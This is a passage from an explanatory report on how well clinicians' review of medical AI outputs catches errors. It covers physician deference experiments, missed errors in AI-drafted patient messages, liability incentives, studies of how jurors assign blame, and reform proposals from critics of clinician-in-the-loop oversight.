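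In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. On average, a physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients.

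Automation bias explains part of this, since people tend to accept a machine's output by default. Vinas and colleagues suggest that two other biases then make the mistake harder to correct. Physicians mostly gave the drug when the AI said it would work, so those were mostly the cases in which they saw it appear to work (confirmation bias). People also tend to believe that a treatment causes recovery when both are frequent, even if most patients would have recovered anyway. A ward doctor who starts antibiotics after every sepsis alert could make the same mistake. Most of her patients will improve, including those who never had sepsis, and each recovery will make the alerts seem better than they are.

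Small samples could partly explain the physicians' misjudgment in the first experiment. Each physician treated an average of about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more in recovery about half of the time, so a careful physician could reasonably have remained unsure whether the labels meant anything. But chance gaps go in both directions and should largely cancel out across 105 physicians, and the physicians' ratings still differed by 18.5 points in the AI's favour.

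It is less clear that the physicians were deferring to AI in particular, because no comparison group received the same labels from a human expert. The researchers had earlier run the task with members of the public, without the explicit AI description, and found the same pattern. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of AI also made no detectable difference to how they treated patients. If doctors defer to any official-looking category, warning them about AI may not help much.

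The task also removed what defenders think makes a treating clinician valuable, because the physicians had no history, examination or test results. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

### Erroneous drafts that doctors sent

A simulation with more realistic material gave a similar result. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 patient messages and edit the AI-drafted replies before sending them. Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,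 for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five addressed the one about a child. Between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

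These physicians would probably have missed the errors even if they had known the patients better. Correcting the drug name and the vaccination advice required no knowledge of the patient, and the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis.

Physicians also missed errors in drafts they edited. At least 65% missed each error but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth changed something and left the error in. This makes it less reassuring that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it, because the logs record an edit whether a doctor corrects a dose or only adds a greeting.

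The simulation included only twenty physicians, and their mistakes could not have harmed a real child. Clinicians in live pilots also ignored most drafts, so many bad ones would never have reached a patient. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the simulated drafts had significant errors. Biro and colleagues think physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. A better model would produce even more sound drafts, which might reduce vigilance further.

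AI advice can lead doctors to make errors they would not have made alone. Michael Bernstein, who studies how radiologists work with AI at Brown University, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that his team's radiologists sometimes answered correctly without the AI but incorrectly after it made a mistake.

### Time to check

In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Editing may still be quicker than writing the notes herself, but she has to do most of it between patients or after the last one has left.

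Requiring a doctor to approve every AI output ensures that she signs each one, but not that she has time to read it. Suppose she can spare 50 minutes a day for 100 drafts, or 30 seconds each. If the clinic adds chart summaries and risk alerts, bringing the total to 200 outputs in the same 50 minutes, she has 15 seconds for each. The hospital's records will still show that she reviewed 100% of outputs.

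Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that most physicians are poorly prepared for this burden. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, reports his view that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is short. Small hospitals also lack the staff to test a tool on their own patients before installing it. They therefore rely more on their clinicians' checks, but are also the least likely to give clinicians time for them.

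The problem is worse in poorer countries. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in the *Lancet* in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues call oversight that depends on constant human availability "structurally unrealistic" where clinicians have very large patient loads, and say it may add to the risk. These points come from extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted for a global health network. The Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult are a partial exception, because the background check interrupted clinicians only when it found a concern.

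### The cost of disagreeing

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she overrides the flag and the tool is right, she has also delayed a cancer diagnosis.

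| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy | The patient gets an early diagnosis |
| She overrides it | The patient avoids a biopsy, and she does extra paperwork | The patient's treatment is late, and she may be liable |

Overriding a false flag always places some burden on the treating clinician, whereas the burden of accepting it falls almost entirely on the patient. She could therefore find it easier to order a biopsy even when she is 95% sure that the nodule is a cyst and thinks the biopsy is bad for the patient.

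Clinicians are probably freer to correct a tool that misses disease than one that raises false alarms, though, provided they notice the error. If the tool had called the nodule harmless and she had suspected cancer, she could have ordered the biopsy with little to fear from anyone.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that her fear of liability is reasonable, at least in the United States. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians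 liable for rejecting AI recommendations, whereas legal scholars had worried that physicians would be punished for following unusual ones. In some other legal systems, court-appointed experts decide these cases and may take a different view.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who runs juror experiments at Brown University, describes clinicians' incentive to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone else pays higher costs.

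A hospital in Shenzhen has written rules that create a similar incentive. Under the rules in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for their decisions, and one who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. A clinician who is unsure is therefore legally safer agreeing with the AI, because she may share the liability if it is wrong. Clinicians are also liable for harm if they skip the mandatory verification steps, which gives them a reason to complete the steps but doesn't give them more time to think.

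### Harm prevented and work added

Whether checking is worth the time depends on how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the clinician catches. Suppose a clinic's doctors check 1,000 drafts a week at 30 seconds each, which takes a little over eight hours. Twenty drafts contain an error that could harm someone, and the doctors catch a third of them, as in the simulation. They spend about 75 minutes per error caught. If a better model makes two such errors per 1,000 drafts, they spend 12.5 hours per error caught, or more if they also become less vigilant and catch a smaller share.

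Twelve hours of reading would be worthwhile if the error concerned a child's ketoacidosis, but a terrible use of doctors' time if it were an awkward sentence about parking. A rule that treats every output alike ignores this difference.

Errors in AI drafts can also add to doctors' work, as the title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) indicates. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians and developed a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. Burdick, who worked on the study, told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than writing it from scratch. The team also tuned AI models to match physicians' style, and thinks the improved drafts could save a physician an hour or two a day. That projected saving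 is much larger than any measured in the live pilots.

A reviewer can also make a correct output worse. Suppose the tool gets a share *e* of outputs wrong, the clinician corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she introduces an error into a share *w* of the outputs that were right. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

In the clinic with 20 wrong drafts per 1,000, the doctors correct about seven, so review helps only if they make fewer than seven of the 980 correct drafts wrong. With the better model, they correct fewer than one on average, and making a single correct draft wrong each week would cancel the benefit. Rattan expects such a reversal as AI improves, with the clinician becoming the least reliable part of an otherwise reliable system. He says this has not happened yet, because current systems are fragile, opaque and open to bias from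 their training data.

### Who gets the blame

Clear accountability could justify the approval step even if it caught few errors, since a harmed patient needs someone to answer for the harm. But the physicians in the prostate cancer focus groups pointed out that they remain accountable for tools whose design and workings they don't control.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, tested how a physician's involvement affects how much people blame a hospital. In their first experiment, 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, considered an event in which medical care had injured a patient. They held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone (5.80 on average), less when a physician and AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a physician had acted alone (4.67).

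The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. In the "autonomous" arrangement, the AI does the main task with limited oversight by the physician. In the "sequential" arrangement, the AI produces an output and the physician reviews it or builds on it. In the "interactive" arrangement, the physician makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of action.

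| | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

The sequential arrangement, which is the ordinary review step, did little to help the hospital. Its ratings were slightly lower than those for AI alone on all three measures, but the differences could be due to chance. Only the interactive arrangement clearly reduced perceived responsibility and the likelihood of a complaint. Its effect on the likelihood of legal action was less certain (p = 0.068).

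Mock jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that he had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the first group, 74.7% decided that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 52.9% in the second.

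An earlier experiment by the same team, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), tested whether telling jurors how often the AI is wrong affects their verdicts. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third among participants who were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

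In these experiments, individuals judged short invented cases. Real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. People may also overstate how readily they would sue. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which details affect blame than about how many cases a hospital would lose.

### Protection without a better decision

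In the double-reading experiment, the second look changed how jurors judged the radiologist, but the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

Suppose a hospital reads 20,000 head scans a year and, under either workflow, its radiologists dismiss ten bleeds that the AI had flagged. If all ten cases went to court and the verdicts matched the experiment, the radiologists would lose seven or eight of them with single reading and about five with double reading. If the second reading takes one minute per scan, it would add 333 hours of radiologists' work a year. The hospital may well consider this worthwhile, but double reading would not help the ten patients, because their bleeds would still be dismissed.

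Double reading might also catch some bleeds, for instance by reducing anchoring, but this experiment held the decision constant, so it couldn't test that. Bernstein told AJMC that reading twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability when the radiologist misses something, and that each practice has to weigh the added time against the reduced liability. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to compare radiologists' accuracy on the same scans under different workflows.

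Choi and colleagues suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. A hospital that described its ordinary review step this way might face less blame and fewer complaints without changing its workflow, while its physicians went on approving outputs as before.

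The same can happen with regulators and auditors. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* objects to companies keeping a clinician in the loop merely to defer risk and hold a product in a low regulatory class. Hardian is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, but its objection supports Lawton and colleagues' worry that clinicians will become a "liability sink".

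A safety manager who adds a sign-off after an accident may sincerely believe that it will prevent the next one. She can see that staff complete the sign-off, but not which errors they miss. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that routine reporting doesn't cover many kinds of problems, such as worse performance for particular groups of patients.

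### What the critics would change

The critics largely agree that review by the treating clinician is a weak safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that relying on a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably correct complex systems while caring for patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues call the practice more symbolic than protective. They add that a single reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to particular combinations of groups. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot notice that a tool works worse for, say, older women from an ethnic minority.

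Proposals differ on whether to improve the clinician's review or rely on it less. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which makes the most direct proposal for improving it. They say effective review requires the clinician to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to establish these conditions when they buy a tool and maintain them until they retire it.

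The knowledge the endocrinologist needs would include how many of the tool's "highly suspicious" nodules turn out to be cancer. She would also need a few minutes to compare the flag with the images. She would have authority if she could decline the biopsy without justifying it to a manager, and the ability to intervene if she could stop the flag from automatically triggering a referral.

For now, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians less to do by defining clear and limited tasks for them, with training and continued monitoring. On a surgical ward, one such task might be to check whether pain or bleeding explains a high sepsis score, while somebody else judges whether the model works. Price says clinicians mostly have a corrective role, in which they look for errors and bias and adjust for the situation. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) had already argued in *Humans in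 the Loop* that regulators should decide which of many possible roles a person will perform before adding that person to a system.

In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that places with little medical expertise can use them safely. Experts would then audit random samples. Hardian Health similarly wants manufacturers of AI for chest X-rays to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can "rely" on an output instead of reviewing it.

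Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations, that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

| | What the clinician would do | What others would do |
|---|---|---|
| van de Sande and colleagues | Review outputs under the four conditions | Hospitals create and maintain the conditions |
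| Price, short term | Carry out a few defined checks | Hospitals train and monitor reviewers |
| Price, long term | Little routine review | Regulators test systems with minimal oversight, and experts audit samples |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Deliberate, with AI as one voice | Communities can suspend systems, and organisations carry more liability |

None of these remedies has been tested in a trial, and each has drawbacks. Price's long-term plan depends on audits, which need large samples to detect rare errors, and it would remove the physician whom patients say they want involved in each decision. Deliberating with an AI takes longer than approving its output, and Abulibdeh and colleagues say that clinicians lack time. Moving liability to organisations might do more to make it easier for clinicians to disagree with the AI, because the endocrinologist could follow her own judgement without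 risking her career, but it would not help her notice a wrong output.

The four conditions may be necessary, but they don't guarantee that a clinician will catch errors. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could ignore the labels and saw the result of every decision, yet most still followed the AI. In the message simulation, physicians could rewrite any draft. Both groups might have done better if they had known the tool's error rate, but neither study tested that.

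The conditions can also be split between several people. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examined the discharge of newborns from hospital, where the relevant knowledge is spread across bedside staff, the family, the wider team and the records. Someone who recognises or reports a problem may not control the final decision. Suppose an AI-drafted summary says that a baby is feeding well, and the doctor who signs it has seen nothing in the record to contradict it. The night nurse knows that the baby took half of its last three feeds, but she never sees the draft. Giving the doctor another five minutes with the summary would probably not reveal the error, but showing it to the nurse might.
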